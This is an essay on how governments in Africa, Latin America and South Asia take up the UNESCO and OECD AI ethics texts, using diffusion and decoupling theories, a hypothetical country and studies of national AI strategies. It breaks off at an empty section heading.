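# How International AI Ethics Recommendations Are Adopted in Africa, Latin America and South Asia

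## What do the international AI ethics recommendations ask of governments?

International recommendations on AI ethics are non-treaty agreements between governments on how states and companies should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The broadest comes from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its 193 member states adopted it by acclamation on 23 November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and UNESCO published it as the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), or "the Recommendation". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a shorter text, the AI Principles, in 2019.

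Lawyers call texts of this kind soft law, meaning internationally agreed rules or principles that states accept but that do not bind them legally. No court can order a government to carry out the Recommendation itself. Almost every government has endorsed it, but their next steps may differ. A ministry may write a strategy and do nothing more. Or a parliament may pass a law, an office may open to apply it, and officials may change how they run their computer systems.

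### What a UNESCO recommendation is in law

UNESCO sets standards mainly through conventions and recommendations, both adopted by its General Conference, where each member state has one vote. A convention is a treaty, binding under international law only on the states that ratify it. A recommendation does not require ratification. UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996) defines it as a text in which the Conference formulates principles and norms and "invites" member states to take whatever legislative or other steps they need to apply them at home. The invitation goes to every member state, including those that took no part in writing the text.

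The voting thresholds differ accordingly. Under Article IV of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022), a convention needs a two-thirds majority and a recommendation only a simple one. The 1996 rules even let the Conference convert a draft convention that falls short of two thirds into a draft recommendation, so the weaker form can serve as a fallback for norms that too few states would accept as a treaty. (The AI text was no such fallback. The Conference chose the form of a recommendation at the outset, in 2019.)

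UNESCO's Constitution, which is a treaty, places two binding duties on each member state. It must submit a new recommendation to its "competent authorities", the domestic bodies with the power to act on it, within a year of the end of the General Conference session that adopted it. It must also report to UNESCO on the action it has taken, at times set by the General Conference. A government therefore meets its legal obligations even if it submits the Recommendation to its parliament, decides to do nothing and reports that decision.

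Even the duty to report is weakly enforced. UNESCO's Constitution takes away a member's vote if its unpaid dues exceed the total it owes for the current and previous year, but sets no such penalty for failing to report. UNESCO's older work on culture provides some evidence of how governments treat this duty. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024) examined six conventions and three recommendations, on artists, historic cities and museums. All member states must report on the three recommendations every four years. Fewer than a third did so in the latest cycle, while nearly all parties to the World Heritage Convention reported on that convention.

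Funding and staffing may explain part of that gap, along with legal force. The World Heritage staff had almost $150,000 to train countries in reporting and about $258,000 to analyse the reports. The staff who handle the museums recommendation had no training budget and under $9,000 for analysis. Governments also named a shortage of staff as one of their main difficulties, which presumably affects small administrations most. Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders also found the reports to be of mixed quality, because governments describe themselves, often without giving sources, and many of the questions allow only a yes or a no. Reports on AI could easily have the same problem, since a "yes" to "do you have an ethics policy?" covers many different situations.

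### How the wording came about

Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia served as rapporteur for the negotiations. Her account, UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), gives unusual detail about what different participants wanted. A group of 24 independent experts wrote the first draft in 2020. Experts from 102 member states then met online in April and June 2021. Between those sessions, 70 countries took part in three weeks of consultations and worked through more than 300 amendments.

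Russia proposed a late addition saying that states should apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this went without saying, but the meeting accepted it. The text's voluntary status also helped delegates who wanted strong wording. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, arguing that a non-binding text would not affect national law. In the last discussion, on the role of business, delegates again resisted weakening the language too far, partly because the word "voluntary" was already in the text. Because the text was voluntary, the meeting could keep a long list of demands that a treaty conference would probably have shortened.

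Lower- and middle-income countries helped shape the Recommendation alongside richer ones. Namibia supplied the rapporteur, and Mexico and Bangladesh held two of the four vice-chairs. When the British delegation asked where a paragraph on human interconnectedness had come from, the answer was Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people. But about ninety member states had no expert at the formal sessions, so when their governments endorsed the Recommendation, they accepted a text that others had negotiated.

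### What the 2021 text contains

The Recommendation has 141 numbered paragraphs. It describes AI as systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", rather than adopting a single definition. This description is broad enough to include both a chatbot and a statistical model that scores welfare applicants. The Recommendation covers a system's whole life, from research to shutdown.

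UNESCO's text moves from the general to the particular in three steps. First come four values:

- human rights and human dignity
- a flourishing environment
- diversity and inclusiveness
- peaceful, just and interconnected societies

Ten principles then make the values more concrete, covering proportionality, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public awareness, and governance that involves many parties and adapts over time. The last and longest part contains most of the requests to governments and covers eleven policy areas: impact assessment, governance, data, international development, the environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication, the economy and labour, and health.

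The principle of transparency turns the value of human dignity into something citizens could use. Under this principle, people should know when an AI system has informed a decision about them, should be able to get the reasons if the decision affects their rights, and should have the option of taking their case to a designated member of staff who can correct it. The chapter on governance says the state should set clear transparency requirements for AI systems, but a government can agree with the value of human dignity without ever setting them.

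The Recommendation words some requests more strongly than others. Most provisions say that states "should" act. It says only that states "are encouraged" to develop national AI strategies, which are government documents devoted to AI that set goals for the whole country and are usually not law. The wording is milder still for ethics commissions and AI observatories, which states "may wish to consider". A government that publishes a strategy has therefore met a weaker request than the one for binding rules on impact assessment.

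Compliance with much of the text is hard to check. States should "promote", "foster" and "support" many goals, and a government might count one workshop a year as doing any of these. For some provisions, though, an outsider could find out whether a government had complied.

Impact assessment is the most important of these. Under paragraph 53, governments "should adopt a regulatory framework that sets out a procedure", especially for public authorities, to carry out ethical impact assessments. Each assessment examines what a single AI system is for, whom it could harm and how to limit the harm, both before and during its use. It should include external review and be open to the public "where appropriate". A critic can therefore check whether the regulation exists, whether any ministry has assessed a system under it, and whether anybody can read the result. Under paragraph 57, public authorities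 should also ask whether AI is appropriate for the job at all, and should prohibit a use that would violate the state's human rights obligations.

Paragraph 26 comes closest to a ban, stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring usually means rating people's general trustworthiness from records of their behaviour, then granting or withholding services based on the rating. The wording is clear enough to embarrass a government that violates it, but the drafters defined neither term. A ministry that installs face-recognition cameras across a capital can therefore call them crime prevention and deny that they are mass surveillance. Checking compliance requires deciding whether a system falls under either term, which is harder than finding out whether a regulation exists.

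Paragraph 88 calls on governments to provide "dedicated funds from their public budgets" for schemes that respond to the needs of women and girls, which can be checked by looking for a budget line. Paragraph 127 says users should be able to tell easily whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system, and to ask for a human instead. A journalist could test this by phone in an afternoon.

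The Recommendation's chapter on monitoring leaves the work to the states. Each should evaluate its own policies "credibly and transparently", according to its own conditions. UNESCO is to supply tools, including a method for ethical impact assessment and a readiness assessment, which diagnoses a country's laws, institutions and capacities for AI. Russia objected that the chapter put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job, and wanted both assessments available only on request. Other delegations replied that the text already confined UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". The chapter provides for no inspectors or complaints procedure, and the Recommendation names no body to which a citizen can complain if they believe a government has broken paragraph 26.

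### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's text is older, shorter and more concerned with the economy than UNESCO's. All OECD members adhere to it, including Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico, as do some non-members that chose to join, such as Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Peru. India and South Africa adopted a version of it through the G20, the forum of large economies. UNESCO's negotiators described the G20's AI principles as drawn from the OECD's. Most governments in Africa and South Asia belong to neither group, so the UNESCO text is the relevant one for them. The OECD's principles for those who build and run AI overlap heavily with UNESCO's. Both cover transparency, safety, accountability and respect for human rights. The OECD's five recommendations to policy makers concern investment in research, digital infrastructure, a favourable policy environment, skills and jobs, and international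 cooperation. Adherence to the OECD text is also voluntary, and it has no counterpart to UNESCO's sentence on social scoring.

The OECD follows up on its recommendations through experts and a database more than through formal reports to an assembly. Two years after the five recommendations were adopted, the OECD (2021) published a first account of how countries were carrying them out. It drew on the meetings of an expert working group and on a database of national AI policies that the OECD keeps with the European Commission. The OECD's online catalogue now covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, well beyond the adherents. Governments supply some of the material. For example, a national contact point submitted the entry on UNESCO's text, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2026), and an OECD analyst updated it six days later. Readers can use such a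 catalogue to find out that a policy exists, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone follows it.

### Five levels of adoption

In September 2026, nearly five years after the vote, UNESCO held its fourth global forum on AI ethics in Riyadh. According to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), the agency's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told delegates that governance "struggles to keep pace" with the technology and that the forum would explore how to put ethical principles into practice. The head of the Saudi AI authority, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, wanted common principles with policies that fit each country's priorities and culture. Both can be right, but they leave much of what "putting into practice" means undefined. A government can therefore claim to have adopted the Recommendation on very different grounds, five of which are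 worth distinguishing.

| Level | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsement | The government has accepted the text internationally | A vote, a signature, a statement |
| 2. Policy text | A ministry has written the principles into a strategy, policy or guideline | The published document |
| 3. Binding rule | The state has turned a principle into a legal duty or prohibition | A law, decree or regulation in force |
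| 4. Working institution | A body with staff and money applies the rule | A budget, a payroll, decisions |
| 5. Changed practice | Officials or companies do something differently | Systems that somebody assessed, altered, refused or withdrew |

Marovia is an invented country with twenty million people and a small civil service. In November 2021 its delegate in Paris joins in adopting the Recommendation by acclamation. This is endorsement, and it takes almost no effort. In 2024 the ministry of communications publishes a national AI strategy, written with help from foreign consultants. The strategy cites the Recommendation, repeats all ten principles, and promises impact assessments and an ethics commission. Marovia has reached the second level. International databases list the strategy, and the minister speaks about it at conferences.

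The following year the cabinet issues a decree requiring every ministry to assess an AI system before using it to decide who gets public benefits, and requiring the ethics commission to review the assessment. The rule is binding and fairly good. But the commission has no budget line, its chair has a full-time job elsewhere, its four members have met twice, and it employs nobody who could read a technical file. Marovia has not reached the fourth level, because the commission formally exists but does not work.

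Meanwhile, the ministry of social affairs has used a foreign company's software since 2023 to score poor households for cash payments. No one has assessed the software. A widow whose payments stop gets a text message that gives no reason, and the clerk at the local office cannot see the reason either. None of the documents has made any difference to her. Marovia would reach the fifth level if, for example, the commission hired six people, demanded the file, found that the software marked down anyone who had recently moved house, and got the ministry to change the formula or go back to deciding by hand.

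Countries do not always reach the levels in order. In a country with no AI strategy, a data protection authority working under an older privacy law might still force the same ministry to fix its software. A state can also be at different levels for different provisions, with a firm rule on impact assessment and nothing on gender budgets. The upper levels are much harder to observe. Endorsements and strategies are public documents that a researcher can easily count, while finding out what a clerk does with a score takes interviews, court files or a leak. Counts of countries that have "adopted" AI ethics therefore tend to measure the first two levels.

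### Which countries are in question

Any country can adopt recommendations on paper without following them in practice. This problem is of particular interest in the Global South, which here means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Latin America and Asia, excluding China. China is often counted as part of the group, but it builds leading AI systems and writes rules that others study, so its government's position differs from that of a government regulating imported products. The cases come from Africa, Latin America and South Asia, which includes India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal. Chile and Uruguay are included even though the World Bank classes them as high-income, because they too rely mostly on AI built by foreign companies and it would be odd to discuss Latin America without them.

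India is a borderline case. It clearly belongs in this group by income per head, and the most capable AI models come from American and Chinese companies. But it also has one of the world's largest software industries, a government that funds domestic models, and a market that foreign companies do not want to lose. Its officials can write their own rules without foreign consultants and can try to persuade other governments to follow them. If India ignores a UNESCO provision, the most likely explanation is that its government preferred something else, whereas officials in Marovia might just not have had time to work on it.

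## Why do governments adopt rules that nobody can enforce?

Endorsing the Recommendation takes little effort, but putting it into practice takes more. A national AI strategy takes months of officials' time, an ethics commission needs salaries, and a rule on impact assessment can delay a project that a minister supports. Some governments take these steps even though nobody would punish them for not doing so. Social scientists have debated why since the 1970s, mostly using evidence from older policy fields such as human rights, schooling and science policy.

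One possible answer is that each government is responding only to problems at home. For example, a ministry starts using software to decide benefit claims, people complain, and parliament passes a law. Laws in different countries then look alike because the countries have similar problems. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of markets and democracy, treat this as the null hypothesis, the default against which other explanations are tested. The alternative is policy diffusion, in which earlier choices abroad systematically affect a government's decision, sometimes through an international organisation.

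Diffusion is hard to prove. Simmons and colleagues show that privatisation, financial openness and democracy all spread along an S-shaped curve in the 1980s and 1990s, with a few countries moving early, many following quickly, and the numbers then levelling off. Governments that copied one another would produce such a curve, but so could a shock that hit all of them at once, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Ministers who published an AI strategy in 2024 may have been reacting to ChatGPT without considering UNESCO at all.

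### Four ways a policy can spread

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of policy diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They developed these categories for economic and political reforms, but each mechanism also has implications for when a government would adopt AI policy, what it would write, and whether it would carry the policy out.

Coercion means that a powerful state or organisation changes the incentives of a weaker one. It can be direct, such as a condition on a loan, or softer, as when large countries settle on a standard that everyone else has to work around, or supply most of the experts and economic models. To establish coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure and show that they wanted this particular policy and that the countries adopting it depended on them. UNESCO is an unlikely source of coercion because it has no large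 loans to withhold and does not penalise members that ignore its recommendations. Any hard pressure on AI policy would have to come from lenders, donors or large markets.

If governments adopted AI rules under coercion, the rules would appear around the time of a loan or trade negotiation, closely match the other side's conditions, and lapse once nobody was checking. Some evidence supports the last point. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) cites a study of the global spread of stock exchanges, which found a wider gap between policy and practice where coercion had driven adoption. However, Simmons and colleagues note research suggesting that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outsider to impose the terms. A justice minister who already wanted an AI law might likewise welcome a foreign condition that helped persuade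 the finance minister.

Competition for investors gives governments a reason to copy policies that attract investment to rival countries, even if they would have preferred to keep their old rules. One study in the symposium found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties when their closest competitors had done so. The policy need not actually attract investment, as long as investors believe it makes a country more attractive. But it has to bring benefits fairly soon, because governments won't wait indefinitely.

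A government that adopts an AI strategy to compete for data centres or outsourcing contracts would do so soon after a rival does. Its strategy would emphasise skills, investment and innovation, and it would introduce the tax breaks before it staffed a complaints desk. Competition is a weak explanation for a ban on social scoring, because such a ban attracts no investors unless foreign customers or regulators insist on safeguards. They do so in the Brussels Effect, the spread of European Union rules abroad through the pull of its market and the example of its laws.

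Learning means that officials change their beliefs after seeing evidence from elsewhere. Formal models describe this as Bayesian updating, in which a government starts with an estimate of how likely a policy is to work and revises it as results come in from other countries. The government can still reach the wrong answer, because officials have limited time and look at a few famous successes or at countries they already talk to. In another of the symposium's studies, rich countries that were cutting public employment took notice of evidence that cuts had helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that large public sectors had helped it.

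Governments can learn from a rule's results only after others have tried it. Few governments had run AI impact assessments for long by 2022, so one that required them that year had little to learn from. Adoption through learning should therefore come late and unevenly, after a government has had some success with the rule. The adopted wording should show signs of editing, with provisions that failed elsewhere removed. Follow-through should be better than under the other mechanisms, because officials who adopt a rule expecting it to work have a reason to apply it.

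Emulation means adopting a policy because respected states have adopted it, whether or not anyone knows it works. Ministers may sincerely believe they have chosen best practice, but they often cannot tell which policy is better, so they rely on the prevailing theory, expert advice, or the example of countries that share their language or history. For example, countries of every ideology and income level expanded mass schooling between 1950 and 1970. Governments that Amnesty International criticised for abuses also signed human rights treaties, as other governments did.

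Emulation may have little effect on practice. Simmons and colleagues report research by David Strang and Patricia Chang on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries, because the poorer ones lacked the money. Simmons and colleagues think the norm was strong enough to attract governments that could not fulfil it, and they do not take the failure to raise spending as a sign of bad faith.

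In AI policy, emulation would show up as strategies that cluster after a prominent text or summit, including in countries that hardly use AI. The documents would repeat the standard list of principles, perhaps with provisions that had no application at home, and what followed would depend on how much money and staff the government happened to have. (Shared wording alone proves little, because a consultant or a lender could produce it too.)

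The four mechanisms overlap. A loan officer who recommends an AI strategy may be applying pressure, passing on evidence or conveying what modern governments are supposed to have, and the minister may not know which of these was decisive. Ruling out a mechanism is easier than identifying the decisive one. If a country adopted a rule before anyone had evidence on it, no lender to the country wanted it, and no rival had adopted it first, emulation is the most likely explanation.

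### How UNESCO taught states to want science policy

UNESCO has run a similar campaign before. After 1960 it encouraged its members to set up national government offices to plan and coordinate scientific research. Only three Latin American countries (Argentina, Brazil and Mexico) had one when the campaign began. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, asked whether the states that then created these offices were the ones that needed them.

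Need does not appear to explain which countries set up the offices first. Finnemore found no correlation between the pattern of adoption and the number of scientists a country had to coordinate, the size of its research budget, or its economic and military reasons to invest in science. The Congo set up its national research council in 1963, when it reported nine scientists in research jobs and spent 0.11 percent of its national income on research. Cameroon followed in 1965 with eighty scientists. Neither country was rich or spent heavily on defence.

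Another possible explanation, based on UNESCO's archives, is that international organisations prompt governments to act. By the late 1960s, UNESCO had completed or begun missions to help set up science-policy bodies in fifteen countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, Tanzania, Venezuela and Zambia. It was also helping other countries, including Nepal, reorganise their existing arrangements. Finnemore found that even when local officials drafted the founding law themselves, they nearly always cited a UNESCO regional conference as the prompt and mostly followed its recommendations.

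Lebanon's case is unusually well documented. In 1961 a UNESCO official, Yvan de Hemptinne, proposed an elaborate three-tier structure, but UNESCO's director-general and another UNESCO office made him simplify it. Lebanon's scientific commission wrote a bill that November. De Hemptinne sent comments on it, wrote a rival bill, and had merged the two by February 1962. His version guaranteed the new council at least 1 percent of the state budget. The director-general told a colleague that the project had "great value as an example", so UNESCO evidently had other governments in mind too.

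Teaching worked faster in some countries than in others. A UNESCO consultant who visited Tanzania in 1967 found that the draft constitution of its research council had sat in the Ministry of Agriculture for about fourteen months. He concluded that few people there were interested, or that those who were had too little influence. Kenya put off adoption for a decade, until 1977, on the grounds that an East African regional body already met its needs.

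Finnemore's results make it unlikely that states created these offices only because domestic conditions called for them. Large payments are not an obvious explanation either, because UNESCO had little money to offer. But many of the adopters had just become independent and were setting up every kind of ministry at once, so some might have created a science council without a visit from UNESCO. Finnemore also concedes that research in UNESCO's own archives may exaggerate its role, and that national archives would have provided a better test. The study measures only whether an office existed. Its main source for this, UNESCO's directories, did not record whether the office did anything.

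Between 1963 and 1979, UNESCO sent science-policy missions to roughly 28 African states and regional bodies. Davis (1983) read about 45 of the missions' reports for *L'UNESCO et la promotion des politiques scientifiques nationales en Afrique sub-saharienne, 1960-1979*, and concluded that many of the resulting institutions existed in name only. Those that did function seem to have had firm backing from a local authority, as in Senegal and Nigeria. Davis gained access to most of the reports on condition of not citing them directly, so readers cannot check these conclusions country by country.

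The reports gave detailed instructions on organisation. They often came with model legislation, and some specified who should sit on each committee and how many times a year it should meet. Visiting advisers had more trouble dealing with competition between ministries, which determined whether a committee could coordinate anything. Davis found that UNESCO judged its programme only by the organisational changes its missions had brought about. A government could therefore count as a success as soon as it created a council, even if the council had not yet influenced any research projects.

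UNESCO had its own reasons to expand the programme. When the American delegate objected in the early 1960s that the OECD already did this work, the director-general replied that the OECD served only its own members. Some states were then proposing a separate UN agency for science, and this threat helped UNESCO's leaders win a 50 percent increase in its science budget. According to Davis, UNESCO promoted the idea of science policy so well that states with only a handful of researchers asked for help with it. Because UNESCO had helped create the demand, requests from governments are weak evidence that they had a problem to solve.

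### Form without function

The idea that organisations might adopt a structure for the sake of appearances goes back to two Stanford sociologists, Meyer and Rowan (1977). Their paper *Institutionalized Organizations* started from a common finding of earlier research, that what organisations do from day to day often differs a good deal from their official rules and charts. If nobody follows the rules, formal structures cannot have spread only because they helped people coordinate complicated work, which was the explanation in earlier theories.

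Meyer and Rowan argued that societies develop shared beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like, such as that a firm should have a personnel department or a hospital should have certain specialities. They called these beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether they work. Organisations that conform gain legitimacy and resources and are more likely to survive, whether or not the new department is useful. But the approved structure often gets in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the structure and lets the work depart from it, a separation known as decoupling. Its members avoid inspecting too closely, relying on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith".

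World society research, which Meyer and others later developed, applies the same idea to states. A modern country is now widely expected to have a constitution, a school system, a science policy and perhaps an AI strategy, and governments acquire these things to count as modern. The theory implies more decoupling where a government has less capacity, because countries with different budgets follow the same model. Consistent with this, research on national science policy cited by Bromley and colleagues found that developing countries were less likely to implement their policies.

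Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. The first is a gap between policy and practice, where the organisation does not do what its policy says. The second, which is easier to miss, is a gap between means and ends, where the organisation follows its policy but the activity has little or no clear connection with the intended result. Bromley and Powell think the second kind has become more common and more consequential than the first, as organisations face growing pressure to show that they carry out their policies.

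Both could happen in Marovia. It now has a decree on impact assessment but no assessments, which is a gap between policy and practice. Suppose the commission then gets its budget and hires six people. Every ministry, including social affairs, submits a forty-page form. The commission checks that each box contains an answer and publishes the number of forms in an annual report. An evaluator who counted assessments would report excellent compliance. But the ministry of social affairs' software would still mark down anyone who had recently moved house, because no question on the form would reveal this, and the widow would still get a text message that gives no reason.

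Bromley and Powell expect that when no one can easily tell whether an activity achieves its aim, organisations will add staff and procedures to monitor it, reform themselves continually, and often divert resources from their main work. This is serious for a small administration. If Marovia has only five officials who can read a technical file, and all five spend the year on forms, the decree may have left the country less able to examine the one system that matters.

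In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock make a related argument about whole governments. They use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the outward form of a capable institution without acquiring its ability to function. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake may escape predators by having the colours of a venomous one. A country can pass a model procurement law, open an anti-corruption bureau and draw up an organisation chart, and still be unable to buy school desks without corruption.

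This argument extends Meyer and Rowan's by explaining why the problem lasts. Outsiders can see a law or an agency much more easily than they can see whether officials are getting better at their jobs. If donors and investors reward what they can see, a government can keep earning money and praise from new reforms while its abilities stay the same, and an official who works patiently on one dull problem goes unrewarded. The three also warn that a weak organisation given a task far beyond its capacity may collapse and lose what ability it had. They recommend starting with a problem that local people have identified and trying out solutions, letting the institution's form come later.

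Governments that adopt rules they cannot enforce are not necessarily being dishonest. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some of these gaps were deliberate, while others emerged from local responses that nobody had coordinated. Similarly, a ministry that publishes AI principles and then does nothing may have planned to do nothing, or the only official interested in the principles may have left for a private-sector job.

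The reason an organization adopts a document does not determine what happens to it afterward. Bromley and colleagues interviewed the leaders of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some had written one because a funder required it, others on the advice of a board member or after a training course. Some leaders became fervent believers in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. The study relied on leaders' accounts of their own charities, most of them small and all of them American, so it provides little direct evidence about ministries. But it is a reason to check what happened after a strategy was adopted before concluding that the strategy is empty.

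Those who promote a policy may not worry much about the gap either. Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, challenge the usual assumption in this literature that promoters want the practice to work as described. Davis gives an example from French-speaking Africa. After independence, France still controlled many of the research centres in its former colonies. Once an African government had a formal science policy, even one it never carried out, France could say that its research served priorities the host country had set, which helped protect it from the charge of neocolonialism.

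### What an empty promise can still do

The sceptical theories treat the international text as the original and the national version as a more or less faithful copy. Amitav Acharya objected to this view in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), a study of how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) responded to two foreign ideas in the 1990s. The first was that governments should discuss their security together in a standing forum. ASEAN's members adapted it to their habit of informal consultation, and in 1994 they founded a forum that still meets. The second was that states may concern themselves with serious abuses inside their neighbours' borders. Thailand proposed a mild version in 1998, but most other members rejected it because it broke with their rule of non-interference.

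Acharya uses the term "localisation" for successful adoption, in which local actors rework an imported norm to fit their own beliefs, institutions and interests. On this view, differences from the original can be a good sign, because they show that someone cared enough to change it. A national AI policy that copied the Recommendation word for word would be more worrying than one that left out half of it and rewrote the rest around a local concern such as crop insurance.

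UNESCO's science programme had at least one case of this. In the 1970s an African government, which Davis does not name, counted traditional healers, craftsmen and griots (West African oral historians and musicians) among its scientific personnel, although UNESCO's standard model did not include griots. At the government's request, the visiting adviser ran a series of public debates and seminars on science policy as well as the usual interviews with bureaucrats. Davis does not say whether this led to better research.

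Ministers and officials usually do the localising, and they may reject provisions on surveillance as unsuited to the national culture. ASEAN, for example, kept the forum but turned down the idea that would have exposed governments to criticism. Localisation can therefore explain why part of a text becomes established, but that part may not be the one that protects people.

Human rights research supports a different reply to the sceptics. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared the treaties that 153 countries had ratified with how much their governments repressed people between 1976 and 1999. Ratification did not by itself lead to better treatment, and sometimes treatment was worse afterwards. They suggest that ratifying a treaty could make a government look respectable and so reduce the pressure on it. So far, these findings fit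 decoupling, even though the treaties were binding.

But they also found that governments behaved better where citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. They argue that treaties made human rights a standard that no government could openly reject, and that activists could then hold governments to it. Campaigners are in a stronger position when they can ask a minister to keep a promise instead of asking for a favour. Even if the government made the promise insincerely, breaking it can become damaging ten years later.

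Both results are open to doubt. Countries with many links to international organisations tend to be more open in other ways, which could explain some of the better treatment. The finding that repression grew after ratification relies on reports by outside monitors, and in 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that monitors had become stricter over the years. After he corrected for this, states that had ratified the Convention against Torture had better human rights records than states that had not. Comparisons of AI scandals could be skewed in the same way, because a country with active journalists and researchers will have more scandals on record than one where nobody investigates.

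The argument about activists only partly applies to AI. Campaigners can quote a recommendation almost as well as a treaty, and the sentence on social scoring is easy to quote. But evidence of violations may be harder to gather. Human rights groups can often find a prisoner's family and photograph injuries. To show that a welfare algorithm treats people unfairly, a group must first learn that the algorithm exists, then obtain documents about it and find someone who can interpret them. Where no such group exists, or no law gives it access to documents, there might be nobody to hold a government to the recommendation it endorsed.

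Weak institutions can also serve purposes other than their stated one. Davis concluded that the African science bodies had not tied research to economic development as UNESCO intended. But they did help some governments formalise their relations with foreign research organisations, and UNESCO's advisers encouraged those governments to use science policy to monitor what French institutes were doing on their territory. Davis thinks this may have helped to decolonise some of that research. An AI office that fails to regulate its own government might similarly be useful for asking a foreign supplier what its software does.

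UNESCO's closest precedent for the AI text is its Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights of 2005. The declaration is also non-binding, and it calls for independent ethics committees to review medical research and advise on policy. UNESCO then set up a programme to help governments found national committees and train their members, and several founded one with that help. The number of committees is a poor measure of success, for the same reason that the number of science councils was. A better measure would be how often researchers have changed or dropped a study because of a committee.

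### What one would observe

Researchers can distinguish these theories by looking at what governments do, but seldom from a single document. More than one theory can hold in the same country. For example, a ministry might copy a text to look modern, do nothing with it for five years, and then be sued by someone who quotes it.

| If this is right | When governments act | What they write | What happens next |
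|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decision | After a problem at home | Rules aimed at that problem | They apply the rules where the problem arose |
| Coercion | Around a loan, grant or trade deal | The other side's conditions | Compliance lasts while somebody checks |
| Competition | Soon after a rival for investment | Mostly skills, incentives and innovation | Investors get their benefits first |
| Learning | Late, after results elsewhere | An edited version, without what failed | Officials apply it and adjust it |
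| Emulation | In a cluster, whatever the local need | The standard principles | It depends on money and staff |
| Policy–practice decoupling | At any time | A full set of commitments | Daily work stays the same |
| Means–ends decoupling | At any time | Detailed procedures | Officials follow them, and people affected notice no difference |
| Isomorphic mimicry | When outsiders reward reform | Model laws and new agencies | Reforms continue, and ability does not improve |
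| Localisation | After debate at home | Some parts rewritten, others left out | The rewritten parts get budgets |
| Civil society leverage | At any time, often insincerely | A promise that people can quote | Change comes years later, after a campaign or court case |

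## Have national AI strategies taken up the same ethical principles?

If governments adopt AI policy by emulation, their strategies should contain much the same principles even when their countries' needs differ. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) compared an unusually large set of documents. They searched for national AI strategies in 205 countries and territories and found them in 95 by the end of 2025, with another 30 governments still writing one. They counted only documents that dealt solely with AI and covered the whole country, so a digital strategy with a chapter on AI did not qualify.

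Faveri and Bhasin examined 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the African Union (AU), the European Union (EU) and the Nordic and Baltic states. They left out strategies that they could not obtain or that were not in English, and counted each updated version as a separate document. They read the documents once to list recurring themes and again to mark each theme as present or absent. They grouped the themes into goals (what a government wants to achieve), approaches (how it plans to achieve them) and principles (what it promises to respect in doing so).

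| Theme | Type | National strategies, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Legislation and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
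| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that a strategy must now mention ethics to be credible, but that far fewer strategies make the commitments that would give ethics substance. They warn of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to look responsible without acting on it.

The agreement on ethics is partly a result of how broad the category is. "Ethical AI use" covers ten themes, including privacy, transparency, dignity, safety and reliability, so a government that promised only privacy and another that promised only reliability could both be among the 68.

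The low figure for human rights counts only strategies that treat human rights as a goal of AI policy. The list has a separate entry for human rights as a principle, for which Faveri and Bhasin give no total, so some of the other 51 strategies may well promise to respect rights. Similarly, the figure for public consultation counts only strategies that propose consulting people in future. It leaves out any government that consulted the public on the strategy itself but proposed no further consultation.

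Because the list of themes came from the strategies, it does not match UNESCO's. It has no entry for human oversight, proportionality, ethical impact assessment or social scoring. A strategy that repeated all ten of UNESCO's principles would get the same mark for ethics as one that left out half of them.

*AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) checked the AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies for each ethical principle separately. It found privacy in all six strategies, accountability and transparency in five each, fairness in four, and human oversight in only three. Most of these states are very rich, so the numbers do not carry over to Africa or South Asia. But all six strategies mention ethics, so checking only for that would miss the differences between them.

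### How much of the Global South is in the sample?

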